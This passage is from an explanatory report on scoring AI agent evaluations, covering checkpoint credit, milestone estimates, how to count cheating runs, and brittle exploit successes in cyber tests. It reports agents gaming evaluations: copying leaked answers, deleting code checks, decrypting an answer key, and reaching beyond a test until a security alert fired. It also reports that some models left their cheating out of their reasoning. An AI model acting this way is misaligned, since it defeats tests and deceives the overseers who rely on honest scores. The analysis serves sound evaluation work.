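The checkpoint score depends on how evaluators divide the task. If they split the first step into five smaller checkpoints that the agent always passes or fails together, its score in full runs rises from 23% to 37%. The score also doesn't show how progress is distributed across runs. An agent that completes the whole task in half its runs and passes no checkpoints in the rest scores 50%, and so does one that always stops after the second step.

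### DeepRed and the published solution

Checkpoints are most useful when no agent finishes the task. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on DeepRed, a set of ten capture-the-flag challenges in which an agent works from one virtual machine and has at most 60 steps to try to take control of another. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag in any challenge, so end-to-end success could not have ranked the agents. The paper instead scores them on checkpoints taken from published solutions, which include identifying a service, recovering a password and gaining a first foothold on the target.

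Ten models attempted each challenge three times. GPT-5.1 Codex Max reached 35% of checkpoints on average, MiniMax-M1 came second with 22%, and the weakest model reached 5%. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps and then tended to get lost. The researchers excluded models above a price limit, so 35% does not measure what the strongest agents could do, even in April 2026.

Someone has to decide which checkpoints a run reached, which took the human raters several hours per run at first and just under an hour with practice. They agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.78. To save time, the researchers had one language model summarise each run and a second one judge the summary. The best pairing agreed with the human raters almost as well, with a kappa of 0.72. But when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human raters was worse than chance for all four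 judge models. Presumably its summaries lost or distorted evidence the judges needed.

A published solution usually describes only one way to solve a challenge. An agent that took another route could capture the flag and still miss most of the checkpoints, scoring below an agent that followed the expected route halfway. Giving full marks to any legitimate run that reaches the goal would fix that problem, but an agent that got halfway along an unlisted route would still score too low. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each route. They report that their ten challenges have only one route each and that they saw no exceptions in the runs they read. Those runs are weak evidence about the later stages, which agents seldom reached.

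### ExploitBench and its ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on attacking Chrome's V8 engine. It divides an attack into 16 capabilities in five tiers, and a program rather than a language model checks each one. The agent starts with one of 41 known bugs and the patch that fixed it. It has 300 turns and can submit any number of attempts.

The program runs each submission on copies of V8 that the agent cannot alter. It checks whether a submission triggers the bug by comparing the results on the vulnerable and repaired versions. It checks for control over memory by setting a challenge with a fresh random value that the agent could not have known in advance.

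For the more advanced capabilities, a submission has to pass three rounds, each with new random values and a new memory layout. In the main experiment, 429 submissions contained a hard-coded address, and none earned credit. Each round works like a small held-out variant that tests solution transfer, but only to other memory layouts. Lee and Brumley did not test whether an attack would still work on a different version of V8.

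Once an agent demonstrates a capability during a run, it keeps the credit even if its later submissions can't repeat it. This lets agents develop the parts of an attack separately, but it also means that an agent's list of capabilities may come from several programs that never worked together. The rule also makes the three rounds less strict than they seem. If an attack works half the time and the rounds are independent, one submission has a 12.5% chance of passing all three, but the chance that at least one of ten submissions does so is 74%.

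The published results are even more generous because they count a capability if any of three runs achieved it. That is reasonable for Lee and Brumley's purpose of finding the most a model can do. The table shows the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each level.

| Model | Ran the faulty code | Triggered the bug | Gained capabilities inside the sandbox | Gained capabilities beyond the sandbox | Ran code of its own |
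|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sandbox is a barrier that separates the memory used by a web page's code from the rest of the program. Running the faulty code hardly distinguishes the models, because the patch shows them where the faulty code is. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks above GPT-5.5 inside the sandbox and below it outside, so their order depends on the checkpoint.

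Mythos Preview reached the top level on 18 bugs, typically in two of the three runs. It gained capabilities inside the sandbox on 35 bugs but got no further on 14 of them. This drop is far larger than those at the levels on either side, so the sandbox was the main obstacle for Mythos Preview too. Lee and Brumley's statement that it met no boundary within the ladder applies only to the 21 bugs on which it had already got past the sandbox.

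An average over all 16 capabilities makes the models look much closer together than a count of the bugs on which they reached the top tier. The benchmark's leaderboard publishes such an average, which Epoch AI describes as the mean fraction of capabilities an agent demonstrates across runs. The Decoder reports averages of 9.90 capabilities for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5, while Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 21 bugs and GPT-5.5 on 2. Mythos Preview's score is therefore 1.8 times GPT-5.5's on the average and about ten times on the count. Some of that difference arises because the average includes every run and the count uses only the best. The 21 also combines two versions of the test, one of which gives the agent extra prompts, as Cheng and colleagues explain.

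Those prompts illustrate how partial credit can rise without a rise in full success. The test software automatically prompts an agent that has not submitted anything for 50 turns to submit what it has, and after three quarters of the turns it advises the agent to secure the highest capability still within reach. With the prompts, GPT-5.5 gained capabilities inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but got beyond it on one instead of two. Mythos Preview got beyond the sandbox on 27 bugs instead of 21, but ran its own code on 16 instead of 18. Both drops are small enough to be chance, but advice to secure partial credit might well make an agent less likely to finish. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse at every level it had reached, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures.

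Later models have done better. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 had improved at identifying vulnerabilities but was substantially behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them, a difference that a single pass-or-fail score could easily hide. Anthropic's September system card reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench. GPT-6 Astra has scored 100% on the original benchmark, so those bugs can no longer be used to measure further improvement in the strongest models.

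### Multiplying the steps

Evaluators sometimes want to know how likely an agent is to complete a task at which it has never succeeded. If it has a 10% chance at each of four steps, it completes the task once in 10,000 runs on average, and few evaluators can afford that many. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues proposed the milestone method, which tests each step from a prepared state and multiplies the results:

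P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Here Mᵢ means that the agent completed milestone i, and the bar means "given that". With 100 attempts at each of the four steps, the estimate's standard error would be about 64% of the true value. This estimate is rough, but 360 full runs, which involve about the same total number of step attempts, would include no successes 96% of the time.

The method can also give a low upper bound when every attempt fails. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) describe an example from Phuong and colleagues in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. On the task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues started by assuming that every success probability at a step was equally likely. From the ten failures at each step, they calculated a 97.5% upper bound on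 end-to-end success of less than 1 in 2,700.

Forty failures at individual steps can support such a low bound, though 40 failed full runs could not. If the true end-to-end rate were 1 in 100 and the four steps were equally hard, the agent would succeed at each step about 32% of the time, and the chance of 40 step failures in a row would be less than one in a million. Unequal steps would make that chance even lower. At the same end-to-end rate, 40 full runs would all fail 67% of the time.

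All of this assumes that the agent must pass every milestone in the given order. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens without that requirement, using ten tasks, mostly from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. It compared 100 full runs of each task with estimates from 100 attempts per milestone. When success required submitting the correct result at every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on one task. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated success.

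The researchers chose tasks with a strict sequence, so the error could be larger for tasks that allow more freedom. In the web-service example, an agent might ignore the log and search the whole disk for settings files. If the four-step agent had a second route that worked 10% of the time when the first failed, its true success rate would be 15.6%, while the milestone method would still give 6.25%. For a dangerous capability, an underestimate is the unsafe kind of error. Prepared states can also cause overestimates, because an expert may leave the machine in better order than the agent would.

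When an agent could not pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues had an expert look through its proposed next actions, from most to least probable, and pick the first that seemed to make progress. Picking the i-th action multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)), so even picking the agent's first choice halves it. An agent that would get 20 easy steps right every time would have an estimated success rate below one in a million. Højmark and colleagues found that these estimates had little correlation with real success rates and were always too low.

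### What a failed attempt erases

The bound of 1 in 2,700 applies to a single run, but someone misusing an agent could let it retry many times. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same 40 failures to calculate how many attempts an agent could make while its chance of completing the task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They count each try at one milestone as an attempt. The result depends mostly on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

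If the four milestones are equally hard, the highest success rate compatible with the record is 8.8% per milestone, since at that rate 40 attempts all fail 2.5% of the time. Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning. To finish, it needs four successes in a row, and among B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could end. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

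(B − 3) × 0.088⁴,

which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation extends this to 185.

Suppose the agent keeps every milestone it has passed. It then needs only four successes, in any of its attempts. The chance of at least four successes is about 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same record covers only ten attempts.

Many software tasks are probably closer to the second case, at least in part, because files and passwords that an agent has obtained do not vanish when its next command fails. But both numbers also depend on assumptions that the 40 runs did not test:

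- The agent can't skip a milestone or reach the goal another way.
- It is never more likely to pass a milestone in real use than it was from the prepared state, whatever has happened before. This rules out learning from failed attempts.
- Its attempts don't all succeed or fail for one hidden reason.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. Suppose a task has two milestones, and in one campaign out of ten the agent happens to know a trick that gets it past both. In the other nine, it passes neither. Tests from fresh starts would show a 10% success rate at each milestone, and multiplying these rates gives an estimated 1% chance of completing the task. The agent would actually complete it in 10% of campaigns.

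Phuong and colleagues made no claim about repeated attempts, so the reanalysis does not contradict them. But it shows that a bound on one run can have little value without an account of how an attacker would use the agent.

### Checkpoints on held-out variants

The hidden reason could be the configuration. Suppose an agent passes each of four steps 90% of the time on the half of machines with a familiar layout, and 10% of the time on the other half. Its average at every step is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives a 6.25% chance of completing the task. But it completes the task on 66% of the familiar machines and almost none of the others, or 33% overall. As with pass@k, evaluators have to multiply within each variant and then average across variants.

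Checkpoints can show where an agent's skill stops transferring. Suppose agent D attempts the web-service repair 100 times each on the visible machine and two held-out variants. In the second variant, the agent must also give the service permission to read its settings file.

| Runs out of 100 in which D | Visible machine | File in another folder | Stricter permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the fault | 100 | 99 | 100 |
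| Finds the settings file | 95 | 20 | 96 |
| Writes a patch that points to it | 90 | 19 | 90 |
| Gets the service running | 86 | 18 | 2 |
| Average share of checkpoints | 93% | 39% | 72% |

When the file moves, D usually fails to find it, but when D does find the file, it nearly always finishes the task. The evaluators now know that finding the file is the brittle skill, but they have evidence about the later steps from only 20 runs. They could get more by starting D on the same variant with the file already located.

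With stricter permissions, D loses almost all of its ability to repair the service, but it still reaches 72% of checkpoints, so the average makes the loss look moderate. Moving the file lowered that average more than the permissions did, even though the permissions left fewer services working. *Firefox 147* describes a real case in which Mythos Preview's partial credit held up on a harder set of browser bugs while its full success collapsed.

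Evaluators should therefore report both the end-to-end success rate and the number of runs that reached each checkpoint for each variant. They should also state whether runs began from prepared states and whether credit accumulated across submissions, since either can change the score a great deal. If they publish only one score and the question is whether the agent can do the job, that score should be end-to-end success.

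However, end-to-end success alone isn't enough when agents rarely finish, because the transfer gap is then close to zero whether or not their ability transfers. On challenges as hard as DeepRed's, only the checkpoints could show that an agent gets a third of the way through the visible machine but makes no progress on a variant.

That comparison is fair only if the checkpoints mean the same thing on every machine. If the settings file has moved, an agent can't pass the checkpoint "opens /srv/app/settings.conf", but it can still pass "reads the service's settings". DeepRed's graders similarly mark what the agent achieved, regardless of which tool it used.

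## How should graders count successes that bypass the task?

An agent can pass the web-service test by copying the official patch from a folder that the evaluators forgot to clear. Graders who notice this can count the run as a failure, exclude it, or count it as a success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models independently of their developers, tried all three approaches on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got very different results (METR, 2026).

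METR rates models by their time horizon. Its staff estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of software tasks, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which that chance falls to one half. A run counts as cheating if the model raised its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task ruled out. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

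| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It regards any estimate above 16 hours as unreliable on its current tasks, so the two larger numbers would be doubtful even without the cheating. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

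The choice of rule had mattered much less for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR confirmed cheating in 14 of that model's 385 runs, and marking those as failures cut the estimate from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. METR thought the difference too small to affect its conclusions. Still, reclassifying about 4% of the runs lowered the estimate by more than a quarter, perhaps because cheating is more common on the long tasks that influence the estimate most. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents had cheated in at least 16% of apparently successful runs on tasks that take people over eight hours.

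### What each rule assumes

Suppose agent E attempts the web-service repair 100 times on a machine where the official patch is still in a backup folder. It diagnoses and fixes the fault in 30 runs, fails in 20, and copies the patch in 50.

| Copied patches | Calculation | Score | When the score equals E's real repair skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 30/100 | 30% | E could not have fixed the service in any of those 50 runs |
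| Left out | 30/50 | 60% | E would have done as well in those 50 runs as in the others |
| Count as successes | 80/100 | 80% | E could have fixed the service in all 50 |

If graders count the copies as failures, the success rate measures how often E does the job properly when a shortcut is available. This rate understates E's skill if E copied the patch because copying was quicker. It can also overstate E's skill if graders failed to detect some of the copies.

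Excluding the runs where E copies measures how often E succeeds when it doesn't copy. If E copies mostly when it is stuck, this removes runs that would have failed without copying, which inflates E's success rate. It also reduces the amount of data. For Sol, it left METR with no runs on several informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

If graders count the copies as successes, the score measures how often E passes on this machine by any means. That is a reasonable way to assess the test's security, but the score depends on the backup folder at least as much as on E.

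Graders have to decide how to count copied solutions before they can assess brittleness. Suppose E's real skill transfers perfectly, at 60% on every machine, and the held-out variants have no backup folder. E then scores 60% on the variants. If copies count as successes, E has a transfer gap of 20 points and wrongly looks brittle. If they count as failures, the gap is −30 points, and E wrongly seems to do better on unfamiliar machines.

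### Answers on the web and in task files

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report what the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found when it used a language-model tool to search its old test logs. They distinguish solution contamination, in which the agent comes across information that gives away the answer, from grader gaming, in which the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

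On Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, agents found walkthroughs that competitors had posted online, sometimes with the flag included. CAISI also discovered that one task's configuration file accidentally contained the solution and that agents had found it there. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents must fix old bugs in open-source software, OpenAI's o3 looked up newer versions of the code in which someone had already fixed the bug.

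Grader gaming also occurred on SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's o4-mini passed five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding special logic for the test cases. This resembles the GPU programs with special code for the visible configurations, but those programs did run faster on those configurations, whereas o4-mini left the bugs unfixed. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents were supposed to attack a server through a specified flaw, but several models crashed it by other means.

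Successful cheating was rare in these logs. CAISI found it in 0.3% of runs on Cybench and 4.8% on CVE-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, agents cheated by looking up newer code in 0.1% of runs and by gaming the tests in 0.2%. All of these figures are lower bounds, and attempts were far more common. Every model that CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it at least once on Cybench, though no guess was right.

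### Dreadnode's audit of Cybench

The security company Dreadnode found much more cheating on the same benchmark. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) ran 22 models on 23 of the benchmark's medium-difficulty challenges under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The agents could search the web in every run.

| Instruction about cheating | Valid runs | Runs with attempted cheating | Pass rate | Passes without cheating |
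|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 506 | 33.0% | 41.5% | 26.1% |
| Solve it legitimately; don't look for the answer | 483 | 18.6% | 42.2% | 36.0% |
| List of banned actions, with automatic failure for any of them | 506 | 8.5% | 36.6% | 34.4% |

The difference between 41.5% and 26.1% therefore comes from the third of the runs in which nobody had told the agents not to look up the answer. (The middle row has fewer runs because one model ended most of its attempts without doing anything.)

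The last column matters more for the choice of rule. Forbidding cheating raised the share of clean passes by 8 to 10 points, from about 26%. If models had cheated only on challenges they couldn't solve, the share would have stayed about the same. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no instruction, but only 8 of them cleanly. When told to solve them legitimately, it passed 20, all cleanly. A grader who had only relabelled the first set of runs would have credited it with fewer than half of the challenges it could solve. Each model had only one run per challenge and instruction, but Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance accounts for differences of about four challenges, and Opus 4.8's clean passes rose by twelve.

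Excluding every run with attempted cheating from the first row leaves 339 runs, of which 132 (39%) were clean passes. That is closer to the later clean scores than either 26.1% or 41.5% is, although another set of models might cheat for other reasons.

Some of the 26.1% may also reflect a broad definition of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a run as cheating if the agent searched for the challenge by name, whether or not it found anything. An agent could find nothing, solve the challenge itself and still lose credit, so the paper seems to go too far in attributing the whole 15-point difference to cheating. The broad definition is also one reason why Dreadnode's rates are so much higher than CAISI's, which cover only solutions that succeeded because of cheating and come from older models.

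Overall scores sometimes fall when agents are forbidden to cheat. In *CTFusion* (2026), the share of challenges that an agent built on GPT-4.1 solved at least once in three attempts fell from 14.4% to 9.4% under a no-cheating rule. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 12.8% to 10.0%. These totals include cheated passes, so we can't tell from them whether clean passes rose.

Telling agents not to cheat does not eliminate cheating either. Under Dreadnode's strictest wording, eight models still passed tasks by cheating. Runs with forbidden web searches fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which the agent looked for answers on its own test machine rose from 15 to 20.

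### A grading sequence

When graders suspect that a success bypassed the task, they can work through five steps:

1. Inspect the run. Read what the agent did, and include failed runs, since an unsuccessful attempt to cheat can reveal a leak that another agent will find.
2. Classify the route as the intended solution, a legitimate alternative, a leaked answer or a flaw in the grader. Note separately whether the instructions ruled it out. A leaked answer makes the success invalid even if the agent broke no rule.
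3. Repair the leak. Clear the folder, block the website or fix the grader.
4. Rerun the agent on the repaired machine, and on any held-out variants that had the same leak.
5. Report the original score and the new one, with the number of runs in each class.

*FDE-Bench* (2026), a test of setting up software for customers, shows one way to check a repair. Its early task descriptions gave away 58 of the 61 values that the hidden tests looked for, and a program that only copied values from the description solved every pilot task. The developers threw out the pilot scores, removed the values from everything the agent could see, and kept the copying program as a permanent test, because if it ever passes again, there is a new leak.

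The repaired task must still be solvable, or the agent can score only by cheating. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a task that a configuration error had made impossible. A model given this task tried so persistently to reach the institute's test systems that it set off a security alert.

#### Why relabelling is not enough

Relabelling changes the record of what the agent did, but evaluators have to rerun the tasks without the leak to learn what it would have done otherwise. If E scores 30% after they clear the backup folder, it had been copying only on tasks it couldn't solve. If it scores 80%, it had been copying on tasks it could have solved itself.

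Using an improved detector, Anthropic found 11 answers that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic blocked those routes and reran the questions, and Opus still answered 8 correctly. When Anthropic did the same for 11 answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet answered only 5 correctly. Marking all these answers wrong without a rerun would have lowered each model's count by 11 and hidden this difference. Anthropic did this for another setup of each model, marking 3 of Opus's answers and 9 of Sonnet's wrong, although the models could probably have answered some of those questions by intended routes.

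Rerunning only the flagged cases also biases the score, because it gives the agent a second chance. Suppose E copies only when stuck, so its real success rate is 30%. Rerunning the 50 copied attempts would produce about 15 new successes, which would raise the score from 30% to 45%. To avoid this, evaluators should rerun all 100 attempts. Anthropic's reruns may have inflated its models' scores in the same way, though with so few questions the effect on the total score is tiny.

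Publishing both the corrected and uncorrected scores lets readers compare the new result with older, uncorrected ones. Vals AI does something similar on its cybersecurity benchmark CyberBench for tasks that a substitute model answered after the original model refused. Readers can switch the results table to a score that counts those tasks as failures.

### Mistakes by people and models

All of this depends on someone noticing the cheating, which is hard in long transcripts. Dreadnode's transcripts averaged 111 messages, and its first judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tended to miss cheating in those with more than 100. Dreadnode added a program that searched for suspicious commands and phrases, but it raised false alarms because reading a flag file is cheating on the agent's own machine but can be the goal of an attack on the target. When the program and the judge disagreed, the judge reviewed the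 transcript again, and a person decided any cases that were still unresolved.

METR's monitor for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max flagged 27 runs, of which human reviewers confirmed 14. The monitor had caught 95% of known examples from other models, but a test on known examples can't include kinds of cheating that nobody has recognised yet. Human review doesn't fully solve this problem if people mostly read flagged runs. When METR investigated the July 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

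Missing even a few cheated passes can inflate an agent's score. In Dreadnode's audit, GPT-5.4 with no instruction had 2 clean passes and 8 cheated ones. If the graders had missed two of the eight, its clean score would have doubled.

Judges can also mistake legitimate solutions for shortcuts. CAISI's reviewer models often did so until the evaluators gave them the intended solution, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. But a judge that knows only one solution can undervalue others, as DeepRed's checkpoints can. The agent that judges ExploitGym's attacks has the same problem. CAISI recommends combining several reviewer models and treating their disagreements as a sign that the rules are unclear.

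Asking an agent about its cheating doesn't help much. AISI found that models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing any capability result, and even then they say only that, to the best of their knowledge, no model has successfully cheated.

### Is finding the shortcut a capability?

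Some shortcuts take skill. The Decoder reported that in one BrowseComp run, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find the answer on the web, began to suspect a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. That was arguably harder than answering the question. Recording it as a plain failure seems perverse, and someone worried about what AI agents can do to computer systems would want to know about it.

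A success that bypasses the task is evidence of a different ability from the one being tested. People use a BrowseComp score to judge how well a model finds obscure facts, and their own questions don't come with an answer key. Graders should exclude the run from that score and report it separately, describing what the agent achieved and how often. Leaving it in mixes skill at the task with readiness to ignore the rules, as CAISI warns, and two equally skilled agents could get very different scores.

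Successes are harder to grade when the shortcut also exists outside the test. Real attackers have the internet, and CAISI accepts that full access is sometimes the most realistic condition. An evaluator testing whether an agent can attack software with a well-known flaw could reasonably let it read what others have published about that flaw. Looking up the flag from an old competition is different, because real attackers can't look up the solution to a break-in that hasn't happened yet. Evaluators should therefore decide what counts as a bypass based on the claim they want to test, and do so before they see which agents passed.

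The separate finding needs its own evidence. GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of AISI's runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Dreadnode's runs, it did so 57% of the time with no instruction and 9% with the strictest one, so a cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing what instructions the agent had. Success through a shortcut can also fail to generalize, like any other success. An agent that once found a patch in a backup folder may only have learned to look in backup folders. To show that it is good at finding leaks in general, evaluators would have to plant different leaks in held-out variants.

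## How much should a brittle success count in a dangerous-capability evaluation?

In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether its model Claude Mythos Preview could turn known bugs in the Firefox web browser into working attacks. The model succeeded in 72.4% of its runs, almost always through the same two bugs. When Anthropic took those two bugs out of the test, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

This was a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm. Developers use such tests to decide on safeguards and release, and a result of 72.4% could lead to a very different decision than a result of 4.4%. A brittle success is a problem for a company that wants to use an agent for repairs, because the agent will fail elsewhere. Those failures are less reassuring when the skill is dangerous, because someone who misuses it may need only one place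 where it works.

### The Firefox 147 test

An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the bugs in Firefox 147, and Mozilla fixed them in Firefox 148. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview the resulting crashes, sorted into 50 categories, and ran it five times per category, for 250 runs in total. Anthropic told the model to start each run from one category, but the model had to decide which bug to develop into an attack. A run earned full credit if the model read a secret and copied it to another folder, which ordinary web-page code can't do. It earned half credit if the model gained partial control of a crash.

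The target was Firefox's JavaScript engine, running without the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. A full success would therefore complete only one stage of an attack on a real user.

Anthropic published the percentages as charts, which *Firefox 147* transcribes as follows.

| Model | Full success, all bugs | Full or partial, all bugs | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
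|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | About 0% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |

For the first test, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives matching counts of 181 working attacks and 29 cases of partial control.

Anthropic concludes that Mythos Preview reliably recognises the most exploitable bugs. The model used four bugs, while Opus 4.6 used one, and not reliably. Mythos Preview's runs started from different categories but kept ending at the same two bugs, which a skilled human attacker would presumably choose too. This is strong evidence of good judgement, but it also means that the 250 runs were closer to 250 attacks on one target with two weak points than to tests of 50 separate bugs.

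The 4.4% is harder to interpret. Removing the two easiest bugs made the test harder, and Anthropic mentions no reference solutions for the rest, so some of them may not permit a full attack at all. Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of runs, but it rarely turned that into a working attack, either because it lacked the skill or because a full attack was impossible.

Testing a stronger model could help separate these explanations. If it often succeeded on the reduced set, that would show that the remaining bugs are exploitable. Anthropic has since run the original test on several more models.

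| Model | Full success | Full or partial |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.2% | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 68.8% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, run again | 70.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.4% | 87.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | – |

Anthropic published the scores for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and the rerun in its May system card for Opus 4.8. It reported the full-success rate for Mythos 5 in June and the other results in September. None of the three accounts includes a repeat of the test with the two bugs removed, so readers can't tell whether Mythos 5.1 reached 98.0% because it can exploit more kinds of bug or because it rarely fails to exploit the same two.

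### The case for counting it in full

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a single success conclusively establishes that a model has a capability, but that it's unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. Mythos Preview's success in the Firefox test proved only that it could attack a browser engine that lacked its usual protection.

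Anthropic had made the same point about Opus 4.6, which produced two working attacks in several hundred runs. Anthropic called them crude because they worked only with the sandbox and other protections removed, but still found them concerning. With Mythos Preview, the missing sandbox in the Firefox test turned out to be a poor reason to feel reassured. Carlini and colleagues report that in separate work the model wrote a browser attack that combined four vulnerabilities and escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system. The Firefox test could not have shown this ability because it had no sandbox to escape.

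Proving that an attack is possible also doesn't show how much it costs. Opus 4.6's runs cost about $4,000, or $2,000 for each working attack. A criminal group might be willing to pay that, but a teenager acting out of boredom probably wouldn't.

A second argument is that attackers can choose targets that suit their tool. This argument holds if enough worthwhile targets have the weakness the tool exploits, if the attacker can recognise them, and if any of them would serve the attacker's purpose. Software often meets the first condition, because every copy of a browser version has the same bugs. The third holds for a ransomware gang, which locks up victims' data for money, but not for a spy who wants one particular ministry's files.

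It is harder to say whether attackers can recognise suitable targets. Mythos Preview showed that it can pick the weakest of many bugs in one program, but finding a vulnerable organisation is a different skill that tests often leave out. For example, the UK's AISI gave Mythos 5 a starting point and an objective in the tests summarised in Anthropic's June card, so the agent didn't have to select a victim.

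Carlini and colleagues give a real example of how much the choice of target can matter. They ran Mythos Preview once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it could cause. It reached the top grade, complete control over what the program does next, on ten fully updated targets. Someone interested in one particular entry point would therefore have about a 1 in 700 chance of success, while someone who would settle for any of them would have ten to choose from.

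The third argument is that tests give only a lower bound, since better instructions or a bigger budget might produce more successes. Anthropic's April card applies this to results from outside testers, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its token limit. But those tests also lacked active defenders, who might have stopped it. A score can therefore be a lower bound on what the model can do and still overestimate how well it would do in attacks on a well-defended company.

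### The case for discounting it

Real targets differ from test targets, often in ways that make attacks harder, and basic protection can matter a lot. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, in 6 of 10 attempts. No model that AISI tested has completed "Doing Life", a similar network with some ordinary defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. Standard defences also stopped most of the attacks in ExploitGym.

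The first result still matters despite the second. Many organisations presumably have networks as weak as the one in "The Last Ones", so the comparison is better evidence about who is at risk than about how much risk there is. The failure in "Doing Life" was also narrow, since the furthest any model got was step 21 of 23.

Defences also change over time. Mozilla fixed the Firefox bugs before Anthropic turned them into a test, so an attack that depends on them won't work against an up-to-date browser. But some people don't update, and Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can write attacks for flaws that are publicly known but not yet widely fixed. A fix also stops only the finished attack, so the agent can start again on the next bug. Future versions of a program may well contain bugs as easy to exploit as the two that Anthropic removed.

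The removal test supports a different objection, that a narrow success predicts little about other cases. Using 72.4% to predict Mythos Preview's success rate on the remaining bugs would have overestimated it by a factor of 16. Yet Opus 4.6's two crude successes were a good warning of what came next. In March, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, but in April it published Mythos Preview's 72.4%.

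According to Barnett and Thiergart, developers' safety policies rely on early signs of this kind. Evaluators look for a weaker form of a dangerous skill and expect to have time to prepare before the full form appears. Barnett and Thiergart warn that this time may be too short or that there may be no early sign. A rare, brittle success may therefore be more useful for deciding when to prepare safeguards than for estimating present harm.

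Another reason to discount brittle successes is that false alarms do harm. If any success counted in full, Opus 4.6 with 0.8% would need the same treatment as Mythos 5.1 with 98.0%. Anthropic acknowledges in its September card that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of Mythos 5.1, block some harmless work, so people who defend computer systems lose some of the model's help.

### Two agents with the same average

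Much of the disagreement arises because people picture different attackers. Suppose a piece of software has ten equally common configurations. One agent, the specialist, succeeds 80% of the time on one configuration and never on the other nine. Another, the generalist, succeeds 8% of the time on each. Both average 8%, so a report that gave only the average would make them look equally dangerous.

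| What the attacker does | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a target with the vulnerable configuration, one try | 80% | 8% |
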